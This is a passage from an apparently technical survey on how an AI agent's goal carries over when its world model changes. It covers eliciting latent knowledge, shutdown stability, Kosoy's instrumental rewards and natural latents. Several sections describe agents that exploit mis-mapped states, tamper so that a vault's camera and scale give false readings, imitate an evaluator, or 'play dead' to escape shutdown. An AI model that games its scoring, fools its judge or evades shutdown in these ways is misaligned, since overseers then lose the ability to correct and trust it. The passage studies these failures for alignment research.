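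In the sealed room, one more action would be enough to rule out the swapped map. Suppose the agent can also cut the power, which always leaves the light off. Under the swapped map, the old model predicts that cutting the power leaves the light on, which contradicts the new model.

*Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, a forum post that preceded the report on eliciting latent knowledge, suggests extending this test to changes that people describe in words, such as turning the camera slightly. If c maps the AI's states s′ to a person's, and f′ and f apply a described change t in the two models, the requirement is

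c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

The post reports no way to make this work. It is hard to learn what a described change does to the AI's internal states without already having the map.

A simpler remedy is to have somebody look into the room once and report whether the light is on. This one confirmed match rules out the swapped map. More complicated models may have many symmetries, and people would need enough confirmed matches to rule out every symmetry that affects the goal.

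### Copies of the old world

A map can also attach the goal to the wrong thing if the new world contains something that resembles the old model more closely than the real thing does. A simulation of the old model's world is one example.

Suppose the real corridor has five cells and no end sensors. Beside it, a computer runs a game in which a figure moves through four cells, copying the agent's moves. Each state of the new model specifies both positions. A map based on the figure's position preserves the moves exactly, but one based on the agent's own position can't, because the corridor has five cells and the old model has only four. A method that trains a single map to make predictions agree, like Viteri's, would therefore favour the map based on the figure's position.

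The agent then wants the figure to be at the right end. This does no harm as long as the figure copies the agent, because walking right moves both to the end. But if the new model includes a way to edit the game, the agent can put the figure in cell 4 without moving itself.

The same could happen to a diamond maximizer whose old model treats carbon atoms as indivisible. Real carbon atoms have parts, but a simple chemistry program may represent them as indivisible, exactly as the old model does. A purely structural map could then give simulated diamonds the score meant for real ones.

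The closest published objection reverses this setup by putting the computer inside the old model. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a post that grew out of a week's work with Paul Christiano, describes a person who sees only how many cells are alive in each very large block of the grid. This person thinks in terms of stable regions, churning "soup" and small moving patterns called gliders, while an AI models every cell. The post considers training a map from the AI's states to the person's, using the same two-route test that Viteri later used.

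A map that sends everything to the empty grid passes this test, and Viteri's loss risks the same kind of collapse. Training that penalises uncertainty favours whatever the person's model predicts with the least uncertainty, and the person understands gliders better than soup. The post suggests that the map might therefore encode the entire real world in a computer built inside the person's model. Each step of that computer would match the next state of the real world, so the predictions would agree, but the translated state wouldn't describe what was happening on the grid.

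Arbital's AIXI-atomic also looks for diamonds in the wrong world, though for a different reason.

Sensor readings can rule out some of these wrong mappings. A simulated diamond doesn't normally cause the pictures on the agent's webcam, so a map based on it will predict them badly. In the corridor, restoring the end sensors would expose a map based on the figure. If the figure and the agent both start at the left, the figure reaches its last cell one step before the agent does. At that moment the old model predicts "right end", but the sensor reads "neither".

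This answer fails if the copy is exact and stays in step with the original. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) argues that, under certain assumptions about physics and computation, our universe could contain a computer that simulates our universe. Even a perfect old model would then describe the original and the copy equally well. Somebody would have to specify which one counts, and the answer may depend on the goal, since some people would care about a simulated person but have no use for a simulated diamond.

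### Playing dead

Even a map that sends each state to its nearest match can go wrong if the small remaining difference matters. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this problem for shutdown, asking whether an agent that lets itself be shut down in one MDP will still do so in a similar one.

Some states count as safe, such as those in which the agent has switched itself off, and the agent is assumed to be unable to leave them. A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, its value is less than ε below the best possible. An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts. This definition covers all nearly optimal policies, so it doesn't require knowing which one the agent will learn.

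The theorem uses a bisimulation metric based on rewards to compare two MDPs. Each state in either model has a distance to the closest state in the other, and the largest of these distances is the distance between the models. The models may have different numbers of states, so the theorem covers cases where one old state splits into two.

The theorem says that for every (N, ε)-safe model there is some δ between 0 and 1 with the following property. A new model with the same discount factor is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if

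- its distance from the old model is less than δ, and
- every state outside its safe set is more than √δ away from every state inside.

So agents within ε/2 of the best policy take at most N + 1 steps on average to shut down. For instance, if δ is 0.0001, the models must be within 0.0001 of each other, and the safe states must be more than 0.01 from all others. A small enough δ brings the new guarantee as close to the old one as we like.

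The second condition excludes what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. In their example, every move that used to lead to shutdown leads to a lookalike state instead. There the agent can choose an action that earns a tiny reward δ at each step and lets it escape with probability δ. The new model can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet no agent can ever shut down, because no route to the real shutdown state remains.

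We can calculate how close the lookalike is. In the example, Gunter and colleagues weight rewards by 1 − γ and the future by γ, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, distances do too. The distance d between the lookalike and real shutdown is then at most

(1 − γ)δ + γ · ( (1 − δ) · d + δ · 1 )

The first term is the difference in reward. The second term covers the next step, after which the agent is either still in the lookalike or has escaped to a state at most 1 away from shutdown. Solving for d with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001 gives a distance of at most 0.01. If the shutdown state scored 1, the bounded-difference rule would give the lookalike a score of at least 0.99. But an agent that keeps trying to escape succeeds after 1,000 steps on average.

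Discounting causes this error, just as it made g2 a good match for g in the earlier example. But for someone who relies on shutdown being permanent, escape after 1,000 steps is as bad as escape after ten. Gunter and colleagues note that digital organisms in evolution experiments have behaved similarly.

The theorem also leaves part of the mapping problem unsolved. It takes the safe states of the new model as given, so somebody must already have identified them and checked that nothing else resembles them. It guarantees that a suitable δ exists but gives no formula for it, and Gunter and colleagues warn that δ may be extremely small. They add that an agent that eventually shuts down isn't necessarily safe, since it could resist for a while first. Any MDP also satisfies the definition for some N if every move has a small chance of causing shutdown.

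A separate proof covers fixed policies, such as a language model whose inputs change slightly. It bounds how fast the chance of shutdown can fall, using distances between the model's internal representations of its inputs, which take much less computation than bisimulation distances. But the bound can be very loose. With one safe state and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, the chance of eventually shutting down may fall by up to about 10,100 times the size of the change, so a change of 0.00001 could lower it by ten percentage points. The bound may also be less useful for more capable models, because they are better at distinguishing tests from deployment and will represent the two more differently.

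### How an optimiser finds the errors

A lookalike state is most dangerous when the agent has a reason to seek it out. An agent that maximises U(φ(s)) seeks out the state with the highest score, and that score may be high because the state is good or because φ maps it incorrectly.

Suppose the agent can choose any one of 1,000 new states. The true utilities of 999 of them are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the remaining state is worthless. Map A gives the 999 states their exact utilities but maps the worthless one to the best old state, which has utility 1. Map B gives every state a utility that is off by 0.05, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

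| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Largest error | 1 | 0.05 |
| True utility of the state the agent chooses | 0 | At least 0.8 |

Map A is fifty times more accurate on average, but it leads the agent to choose the worst state available. With map B, the agent loses at most 0.1. In general, if no score is off by more than e, the agent loses at most 2e by choosing the state with the highest score. That state can be worth up to e less than its score, and the best state can be worth up to e more than its own score, which is no higher. A small average error doesn't limit the loss in this way, because one state's score can still be completely wrong.

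Testing on typical states is unlikely to reveal the problem. Someone who checks 100 of the 1,000 states at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding no error in map A. The map becomes more dangerous as the agent gets better at searching, because an agent that considers only ten random states will come across the worthless one 1 per cent of the time, but an agent that considers all of them will always find it and choose it.

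Underestimating a state's value usually does less damage than overestimating it. If map A had instead given a score of 0 to a state worth 1, the agent would still have got 0.9. This is another reason to prefer the lower of the two McShane–Whitney formulas.

An exact bisimulation metric limits the worst case for goals that depend only on the signals it compares. Learned metrics do not provide this protection, because training reduces the average error on recorded states and an optimiser may seek out unrecorded ones.

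### Could a mapper guarantee its answers?

An agent could safely optimise with a mapper that never overrated a new state, but there is an argument that no program could learn to guarantee this from a narrow set of examples.

The argument imagines a program that learns to answer a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from two sources. One is a set of easy cases that people have labelled without error. The other is the internal computation of a model that predicts what will happen. The program has to satisfy two conditions:

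- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
- Generalisation: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

By the first condition, any new "yes" must be correct, so people can add that case to the labelled set, train another predictor and run the program again. If they accept a "yes" from any round, the combined answers still never include a wrong "yes". As long as they can always find another predictor that computes something useful, the process can't stop permanently until it has settled every case.

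This conclusion is suspicious because some of those cases depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot rebuilds someone's dog as its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A diamond changed in the same way is as good as before. Examples from people who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't show why the change matters for dogs but not for diamonds. If the program still gets both cases right, it must have learned something about human values from examples that contained no such information. If it gives no answer in such cases, it must be able to distinguish which changes go too far, and on this argument that also requires knowledge of values.

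The argument doesn't prove impossibility, because nobody has shown that the repeated process would reach every case rather than make ever smaller gains. The process also depends on the safety condition being absolute. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving a wrong "yes", the chance of at least one in 100 rounds would be 63 per cent, and the mistake would affect what is learned in later rounds.

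One objection is that the program doesn't have to settle every case. It could return "ambiguous" when a concept no longer clearly applies, and a planner could look for plans that get a clear "yes". People can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding for every arrangement of molecules whether it is a person.

Another objection is that the argument begins with cases that have an objective answer and ends with cases where it is unclear what the question means. The more cases it covers, the stronger its assumption that a useful predictor always exists, so the strange conclusion may show only that this assumption is false for the disputed cases.

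A third objection is that the process could stop at a larger set of cases that clearly follow from the examples. That might be enough, since in many situations the diamond is unambiguously in the vault even though people can't check.

The usual reply to these objections is that the program still needs to recognise where the clear cases end. Moving, rotating and mirroring a dog are all simple geometric changes, but mirroring is fatal while the other two are harmless. Programmers could forbid mirroring, but they would have to anticipate every other change of this kind. The objections weaken the claim that a guaranteed mapper is impossible, but carrying over a goal remains difficult because disputed cases like carbon-14 are exactly where the old goal needs translating.

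A theorem about a simpler problem supports the worry about narrow data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that uses an evaluator's feedback to learn to answer questions. Like the direct translator and the human simulator, an honest agent and one that imitates the evaluator can do equally well in training. This happens, for example, if the evaluator correctly judges all the computer code in the training data but would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive.

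Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training method has no preference between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator. This holds even if the feedback in training is perfect, provided the evaluator would make mistakes outside training. If the evaluator also makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally there imitates the evaluator.

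They assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the ambiguity arises even without an ontology shift. But the theorem doesn't rule out a guaranteed mapper, because the program in the earlier argument can inspect the predictor's internals and doesn't have to treat agents that behave alike as equally good.

*Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* tentatively argues that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people do understand, which is a reason for optimism about concepts that people lack. In its example, an AI builds tiny machines that have no counterpart in the human model. If the machines bias people's decisions, the bias will show up as a pattern in events that people had taken for random, and an AI that knows about the pattern could report it. The mirrored dog is an easier case, because the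 old model already covers starvation. Even if asking whether the dog is healthy gets the wrong answer, asking whether it will be alive in a month should get the right one.

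## Defining the goal on things that every good model shares

An agent needs a map from new states to old ones only because its goal refers to the old states. Programmers could instead define the goal in terms of something that any accurate world model has to contain, so that it assigns scores to the states of every new model. One proposal defines the goal on what the agent would observe under every possible course of action. Another defines it on information that separate parts of the world share.

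### A reward that no experiment can reveal

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but people in Africa and their health are measurable. Kosoy wants to allow rewards like this, which the agent doesn't perceive, but exclude those that depend on things no experiment could detect.

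A world with three states shows why the second kind causes trouble. The agent starts in a state with reward ½. From then on, one of its two actions always leads to a state with reward 1, and the other to a state with reward 0. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and all three states give the same observation, so it can never find out. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knew the right action would collect ½ + 0.9/0.1 = 9.5 in total. An agent that considers both possibilities equally likely expects ½ per step, or 5 in total, whatever it does.

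Kosoy keeps the true, hidden reward and restricts what it may depend on, because replacing that reward with the agent's expectation of it would eliminate the agent's regret. The expectation is ½ at every step, so even an agent that knew the right action would score only 5, although every policy's expected total would stay the same. The goal of having the light on in a sealed room without sensors fails Kosoy's restriction, since no action ever reveals whether the light is on.

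### States defined by what they would show

Kosoy replaces a model's own states with instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probabilities of all future observations for every way the agent might act. We can build it up step by step. With no steps left, there is nothing to observe, so there is only one instrumental state. With n + 1 steps left, an instrumental state gives, for each action, the probability of each possible observation and the n-step instrumental state that follows it. Continuing without end gives the full instrumental state. Two full instrumental states differ only if some policy would give different probabilities of future observations.

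Any world model with the same actions and observations assigns an instrumental state I(s) to each of its states s. If R is a reward function on instrumental states, the score of a state in any model is

U(s) = R(I(s))

The formula does not use φ. If a new model has five cells where the old one had four, we calculate what each new cell would show under every policy and look up its reward.

Kosoy requires R to be affine and continuous. Affine means that mixtures get average scores:

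R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = p · R(θ) + (1 − p) · R(θ′)

Here pθ + (1 − p)θ′ is the instrumental state of a lottery that gives θ with probability p and θ′ otherwise. A single state that behaves exactly like the lottery has the same instrumental state, so its score must equal the lottery's expected reward.

Continuity means that differences in the distant future can change the reward only slightly, which excludes some goals that people might have. Suppose R is 1 if a machine stays off forever and 0 if it ever restarts. A machine with a tiny chance of restarting at each step will restart eventually, so it scores 0, although its behaviour can be as close as we like to that of a machine that scores 1. Kosoy's theory therefore cannot express the goal of permanent shutdown, the property that Gunter and colleagues' lookalike state lacked.

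### How this differs from bisimulation

Two states can share an instrumental state without being bisimilar, even if we compare observations instead of rewards. Imagine a machine that tosses a coin once and, starting two steps from now, displays the result forever. In state *early*, it tosses the coin at the next step and hides the result until the display starts. In state *late*, it tosses the coin only when the display starts. No experiment can distinguish the two, so they share an instrumental state.

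A bisimulation metric based on observations puts *early* and *late* far apart. With γ = 0.9 and a difference of 1 for each differing reading, the "heads" and "tails" displays are at distance 10. A hidden coin that has already landed is 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 4.5 from an untossed one, because the two lead to different displays half the time. One step earlier, the distance between *early* and *late* is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The bounded-difference rule would allow their scores to differ by that much, but an instrumental reward must score them equally.

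This matters when the old model treated something as chance and the new model explains it as the effect of a hidden cause. The new model then contains states like *early* where the old one had *late*. This doesn't affect an instrumental reward, but a method that compares states one by one finds no exact match.

Instrumental states also don't depend on what the agent usually does. The on-policy distance between a diamond and a fake shrank as the agent weighed the pedestal less often. With instrumental states, the two remain different as long as weighing would distinguish them, even if the agent never weighs the pedestal again.

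### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy proves that the allowed rewards are exactly those an experiment can measure. An experiment is a policy that can decide to stop, and that is certain to stop eventually in every possible environment. A scoring rule r then turns the record h of actions and observations into a number. For every continuous affine R with values between 0 and 1, there are an experiment and a rule r with values between −2 and 2 such that

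R(θ) = E[ r(h) ]

for every starting state θ. A single run may give a result that is far off, but the estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average. In the other direction, any such experiment with a bounded scoring rule defines a continuous affine reward.

To construct the experiment, Kosoy splits the reward into a part that depends on the first few steps and a series of corrections for later steps. The experiment picks one of these parts at random, runs just long enough to measure it, and scales up the result to make up for the parts it skipped. Continuity guarantees that the corrections shrink, so the experiment can stop.

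The result describes the state at the start of the experiment, and the experiment may destroy that state. In Kosoy's example, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers to control machinery inside a box. The levers make sounds that hint at what is happening inside, and a shutter covers the only window. Opening the shutter shows the shape of the metal but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin the metal. The agent can open the shutter now and then to learn what the levers do, but to have paperclips, it must keep the shutter closed most of the time and not see them. An agent rewarded for seeing paperclips would have no reason to keep the shutter closed.

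Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's past observations as well as on the instrumental state. These could represent the preference of the collector who wants an original painting and not a perfect forgery, provided the agent remembers which painting it hung in which room. If it forgets, it may never be able to estimate the reward again. Every policy is optimal for some reward of this kind, so we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from knowing only that it pursues one.

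### Extending a goal from one old model

Programmers who have scored the states of one old model still need an R that covers every other instrumental state. The vault shows how much freedom this leaves. Consider only the next reading, and let c be the probability that looking through the camera shows a diamond, and h the probability that weighing the pedestal gives "heavy". Each one-step instrumental state is then a point (c, h) in a square. The old model has two states, "diamond" at (1, 1) with a score of 1 and "no diamond" at (0, 0) with a score of 0. The affine rewards that fit both scores are

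R = αc + (1 − α)h

where α is between 0 and 1 if R has to stay between 0 and 1 across the square. The fake, which fools the camera but not the scale, is at (1, 0) and scores α. The corresponding experiment looks through the camera with probability α, weighs the pedestal otherwise, and counts a diamond or "heavy" as 1.

So the old scores don't determine whether the fake is worth 0, 1 or something in between. The observation-based metric didn't determine it either, and permitted scores from −9 to 10. Here the choice is at least one of experiment, which a programmer can understand and make. If the agent also puts a stone on the pedestal, the fake moves to (1, 1) and scores 1 for every α.

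Kosoy suggests two ways to choose automatically. The first is to take the reward function that varies least. In the vault, the natural measure of variation is the difference between the highest and lowest reward in the square, which is 1 for every α, so the rule leaves a tie. Kosoy expects such ties because the natural measures in this setting are not Euclidean. The second is to take the experiment and scoring rule with the shortest description as a computer program. "Look through the camera" and "weigh the pedestal" are both shorter than a random choice between them, so the result would probably depend on which is slightly easier to program.

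The affine condition can also rule out an old goal. In the coin example, a coin that nobody has tossed is equivalent to an even lottery between hidden heads and hidden tails, so its reward must be the average of theirs. No instrumental reward fits a goal that scores hidden heads 1, hidden tails 0 and the untossed coin 0. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's fitted map would respect such constraints, and leaves open how best to extend a goal.

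### Learning, and the death of the agent

Restricting the reward makes learning possible. Kosoy proves a bound for agents that see the full state but don't know what it means for their goal. For example, a robot that has to sort balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it has to weigh some. The algorithm repeatedly samples a hypothesis about the world in proportion to its probability, acts optimally under that hypothesis for a while, and then runs the reward experiment.

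Measured per step, its regret in the limit of a very patient agent is at most a constant times

∛( (τ + t) · D · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)) )

Here t is the longest average duration of the experiment, τ measures how much an agent can lose by being in a bad position, and D reflects how varied the possible reward functions are. The regret approaches zero slowly as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 makes the agent a thousand times more patient but reduces the expression only about sevenfold. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, also drops the assumption that an agent can always observe its reward, since it may, for example, have to ask a human what the reward was.

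The bound requires τ to be finite, which excludes irreversible mistakes such as the agent's own death. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by stepping in front of the bullets. If the robot receives a special "dead" observation forever after it is destroyed, then every future in which it is destroyed has the same instrumental state and the same reward, so the robot can't prefer the ones in which the person lives.

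Kosoy considers letting the agent imagine itself as a ghost that continues to observe the room but can't act. Rewards could then depend on what happens after death, but Kosoy calls this very fragile. The theory could also allow rewards after death that the agent can't detect, but it would then lose the learning guarantee. Kosoy prefers to add an advisor whom the agent can consult before it does anything irreversible. The agent would then sacrifice itself when the advisor's behaviour shows that this is right. Kosoy thinks a learning guarantee for this version is plausible but has not proved one.

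### What two thermometers have in common

An instrumental state describes everything the agent could ever observe, which is much more than a goal about the temperature of a room requires. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for single variables that carry over from one model to another. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. They take two models that make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents, and ask when the user of one model can be sure that the other model's latents determine her own.

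Their answer is that her latent Λ must meet two conditions:

- Mediation: to someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Λ therefore explains everything that the two have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once Λ is known. The redundancy error ε_red is the entropy H(Λ | X), where X is whichever of X₁ and X₂ leaves more uncertainty about Λ. An entropy of 0 bits means that X determines Λ, and 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

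Suppose a room is hot or cold with equal probability, and two thermometers each take a batch of readings. Each reading is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, and Λ is whether the room is hot. Mediation holds exactly, because only the temperature connects the thermometers. The redundancy error is large for a batch of one reading, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Λ, but much smaller for longer batches.

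### The translation theorem

Let Λ_old be a latent of the old model and Λ_new the latents of the new one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

H(Λ_old | Λ_new) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red

where ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ_old and ε_med is the mediation error of Λ_new. The left side is the uncertainty about the old variable that remains for someone who knows the new ones. For a hot-or-cold question, the chance of a wrong answer is at most half that number. If the new model explains the connection between the thermometers completely, so that ε_med = 0, the limits are as follows.

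| Readings per batch | Uncertainty after one batch (bits) | Limit on uncertainty given the new model (bits) | Limit on wrong translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.94 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 4.3% |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.5% |

Both batches give the same temperature, and the new model's latents have to account for all agreement between the batches. Those latents must therefore contain information about the temperature, whether they describe heat, molecules or quantum fields.

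Wentworth and Lorell give a similar argument for a gas in equilibrium, where the temperature can be estimated from any sizeable chunk and distant chunks are independent once the temperature is known. The argument also applies to de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about two chunks of the region and explains how they are connected, temperature is approximately a function of that model's variables, even if the model doesn't contain atoms.

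A goal with a sharp threshold loses some accuracy. In another of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most flips in each batch were heads. All biases are equally likely beforehand. The two results nearly always agree, and the remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits comes almost entirely from biases within about 0.03 of one half. Any other latent that explains the connection between the batches therefore determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

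The conditions are also necessary if the guarantee has to cover every possible new model. A new model might use either batch of readings as its latent, since each batch contains everything it shares with the other. The old latent must be a function of the new one in both cases, so each batch must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. This part of the theorem assumes that the old latent satisfies mediation, because a variable that never changes is a function of everything and would meet the guarantee even if it failed mediation.

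The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but people still have to find it. One way is to use the new model's latents to predict one thermometer's readings, then apply the old rule for inferring the temperature from readings. This resembles Christiano and colleagues' human simulator and has the same weakness when the readings are false. If one act of tampering always makes both the camera and the scale in the vault falsely indicate a diamond, their readings share that indication, and the theorem guarantees a translation of the indication rather than of the diamond itself.

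### Hot rooms with a draught

Similarity metrics count irrelevant differences that natural latents ignore. Suppose the new model includes a draught that makes the first thermometer right only half of the time. Suppose also that the room never changes, each thermometer gives one reading per step, and the immediate difference between two states is the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs of readings. With γ = 0.9, a hot room with a draught is at distance 4 from an ordinary hot room and 8 from a cold one. Copying the nearest state's score gives the right answer. But if "hot" scores 1 and "cold" scores 0, the bounded-difference rule permits any score from −3 to 5 for the draughty room, because the metric counts the draught as a difference in behaviour.

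The latent is "hot" in both rooms. The draught affects only one thermometer, so it is not part of what the two have in common, and it does no harm as long as draughts are rare enough for each batch to reveal the temperature. But if the goal is to get rid of the draught, the theorem guarantees nothing, because a new model that fully explains the connection between the thermometers may leave the draught out.

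A bisimulation metric has the advantage of considering all of the agent's actions. Natural latents instead assume one fixed probability distribution over X₁ and X₂, and the theorem limits the average error under that distribution. With five readings per batch, up to 4.3 per cent of translations may be wrong. An agent that wants a high score can make these errors common, for instance by pointing a lamp at one thermometer.

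### When the two models disagree

The theorem assumes that the old and new models make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, but people usually adopt a new model because it predicts better. In the discussion of *Natural Latents* on LessWrong, one reader said that a version for nearly identical predictions would be useful. It would imply that if a superintelligence were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, its concepts for that part would have to translate into human ones. The reply was that the theorem can fail when predictions only approximately agree, but that another version, based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, avoids the problem.

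*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is random and unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, tiny compared with a million. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty because that agent expects the input and output to have nothing in common.

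The post partly solves this problem by resampling the observables to construct random latents. In this example, the two agents then differ by only about 100 bits, on average, in what they think each value of the latent implies. For this construction, the post proves a general bound, which weakens as the number of observables grows.

Some commenters doubt that the example shows a fault, because a short experiment that decides between two theories of the brain should change a researcher's concepts completely, even if its result takes only a few bits to write down. Another commenter argues that the divergence is the wrong measure of closeness because the two agents live in "very epistemically different worlds", unlike people and an AI that have learned from similar data, and suggests a measure that accounts for what happens when an agent intervenes. A goal that has to survive an ontology shift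 needs protection in both situations, because a decisive experiment is a common reason for adopting a new model.

### How common natural latents are

According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), typical probability distributions have no exact natural latent. One exists only if X₁ and X₂ satisfy some fixed constraint, such as always having the same temperature, and are otherwise independent. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) adds that 1 per cent noise is enough to destroy an exact latent. But when the noise is small, a useful approximation remains. If X₂ copies a random bit X₁ but is wrong 1 per cent of the time, taking X₁ as the latent gives a redundancy error of only 0.08 bits.

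An approximate latent may also be of the wrong type for the translation theorem, which needs a "deterministic" latent, one that each observable nearly determines. Data analysts can more easily test for a "stochastic" natural latent, which may contain random noise as long as neither observable adds information about it once the other is known. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a good stochastic latent always implies that a good deterministic one exists. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report that they found a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of checking. But in their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

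A computer-checked proof settled the question in 2026. Its first version showed that the deterministic errors add up to at most 1,771 times the stochastic ones, and later versions reduced the factor to 96. No factor below 1.94 works in every case. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 2 would guarantee a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.02 bits, which is excellent. A factor of 96 guarantees only that the error is at most 0.96 bits, which is almost useless for a yes-or-no question.

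### Values that no single part reveals

Some things that people value are not redundant at all. Suppose a safe opens only if two random one-bit keys, X₁ and X₂, match. Knowing one key leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the safe will open. The keys are also independent, so they share no information and their only natural latent is a constant. The guarantee therefore does not cover a goal of opening the safe.

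A commenter on another post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, raises the same objection with a dog. It is impossible to tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, since this depends on how all the atoms are arranged. One answer is to choose larger parts. Wentworth and Lorell do this with 1,000 rolls of an unfair die, where either half of the rolls gives much more information about the bias than the little a single roll gives. Similarly, either the front or the back half of a dog is enough to show that it is a dog.

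Larger parts don't help if the relevant fact doesn't show in them. A reader of the 2025 paper remarked that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. For example, whether a dog is the one somebody raised from a puppy depends on the dog's past, so it may not show in either half.

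## Keeping the old model as judge, or working out the values again

An agent could also keep its utility function defined over the states of its old model. It would plan with the new model, which predicts better, but score outcomes only in the old one. Nobody would then have to restate the goal in terms of the new states or fit a map between the two sets of states.

The old model still needs something to score. Both models use the same actions and sensor readings, so the agent can work with those. For each plan, the new model predicts a history h of actions and readings. The agent then runs the old model on h, as if the readings had really arrived, and gets a probability for each old state o. The plan's score is the average

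U(h) = Σ_o P_old(o | h) · U_old(o)

Suppose the agent starts at the left end of the five-cell corridor and plans to move right four times. The new model predicts the reading "neither" three times and then "right end". This can't happen in the four-cell model, because three moves reach the right end. The history therefore has probability zero, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score. The problem disappears if the old model allows a 1 per cent chance that a move fails. The extra "neither" then counts as a failed move, the last reading puts the agent in old cell 4, and the plan scores 1.

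Keeping the old model as judge protects the goal from a bad translation, because the scores stay as the programmers wrote them however often the agent changes the model it plans with. Slightly wrong translations may be the most dangerous, because the agent would still look normal. If its scores had turned into nonsense, it might do nothing, or behave so oddly that people noticed.

But the allowance for accidents that made the corridor example work also hides things that matter. If a picture of the diamond hangs in front of the vault's camera, the old model's only options are "diamond" and "no diamond", and the plan scores 1. The judge is then a version of Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, and the agent can use its better model to work out how to fool it. If the agent enters the side room off the corridor, the reading "neither" counts as standing in the middle of the corridor, so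 the agent is indifferent to whatever the room contains. With the old model as judge, Pärnpuu's witch-hunting machine would learn bacteriology and use it to hunt witches more efficiently.

A more flexible version lets the agent adopt a new scoring once it matches the old one on what is good, and keep the old one until then. This is a sensible default, but somebody has to choose the situations on which the two are compared. If the test covers only situations that the old model describes well, too many scorings pass. In the vault, a reward for what the camera shows and a reward for what the scale shows are the same in both old states but differ for the fake. If the test covers the fake as well, the new scoring has to repeat the old one's mistake to pass, so there is no point in switching.

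### Inferring the goal from past behaviour

The agent's past decisions are another record of its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning methods work out what someone wants from how they act, and an agent could apply them to itself. For example, a diamond maximizer that began with ancient Greek ideas about matter and has now learned quantum physics could replay its old decisions and look for a utility function over quantum states that would explain them. The new function should lead to familiar behaviour in familiar circumstances, and it can also score states that the old model couldn't describe. But the agent now has many more ways to affect the world, and its past choices contain no direct evidence about those.

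The main objection is that this shifts the difficulty to modelling the agent's past mistakes. Suppose the agent once collected 100 stones, and the new model shows that ten were quartz. It may have wanted carbon crystals and made ten mistakes, or wanted clear, hard stones and made none. If mistakes are independent accidents with a 10 per cent chance each, the first explanation gives these choices a probability of 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, while the second gives them a probability of 1. The agent would conclude that it had wanted clear stones all along, and might fill the universe with quartz.

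The agent mistakenly took the quartz all ten times because its old ontology had one category for both stones. Once the model of its behaviour includes that fact, both explanations predict the same choices, so the record gives no reason to prefer either. But to include it, someone has to describe the old categories and say which new states belong to each, which was the original problem. The method might still extend some old preferences to new situations rather than only translate them.

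### Several heirs to one concept

If the evidence leaves several candidates, the agent could keep all of them and find out where they disagree. Stuart Armstrong calls the problem model splintering, which he defines in a 2022 AXRP interview, *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, as the breakdown of the features on which someone built a goal. Concept extrapolation is the work of extending the goal past that breakdown.

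Armstrong thinks that a concept sometimes has only one real successor. Relativity changed the concept of inertial mass, but there was no serious choice about what should replace the old one. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity (the rate at which energy changes with entropy) and the feeling of being hot or cold. Natural latents would help find the first, but a goal of keeping people comfortable might need the second.

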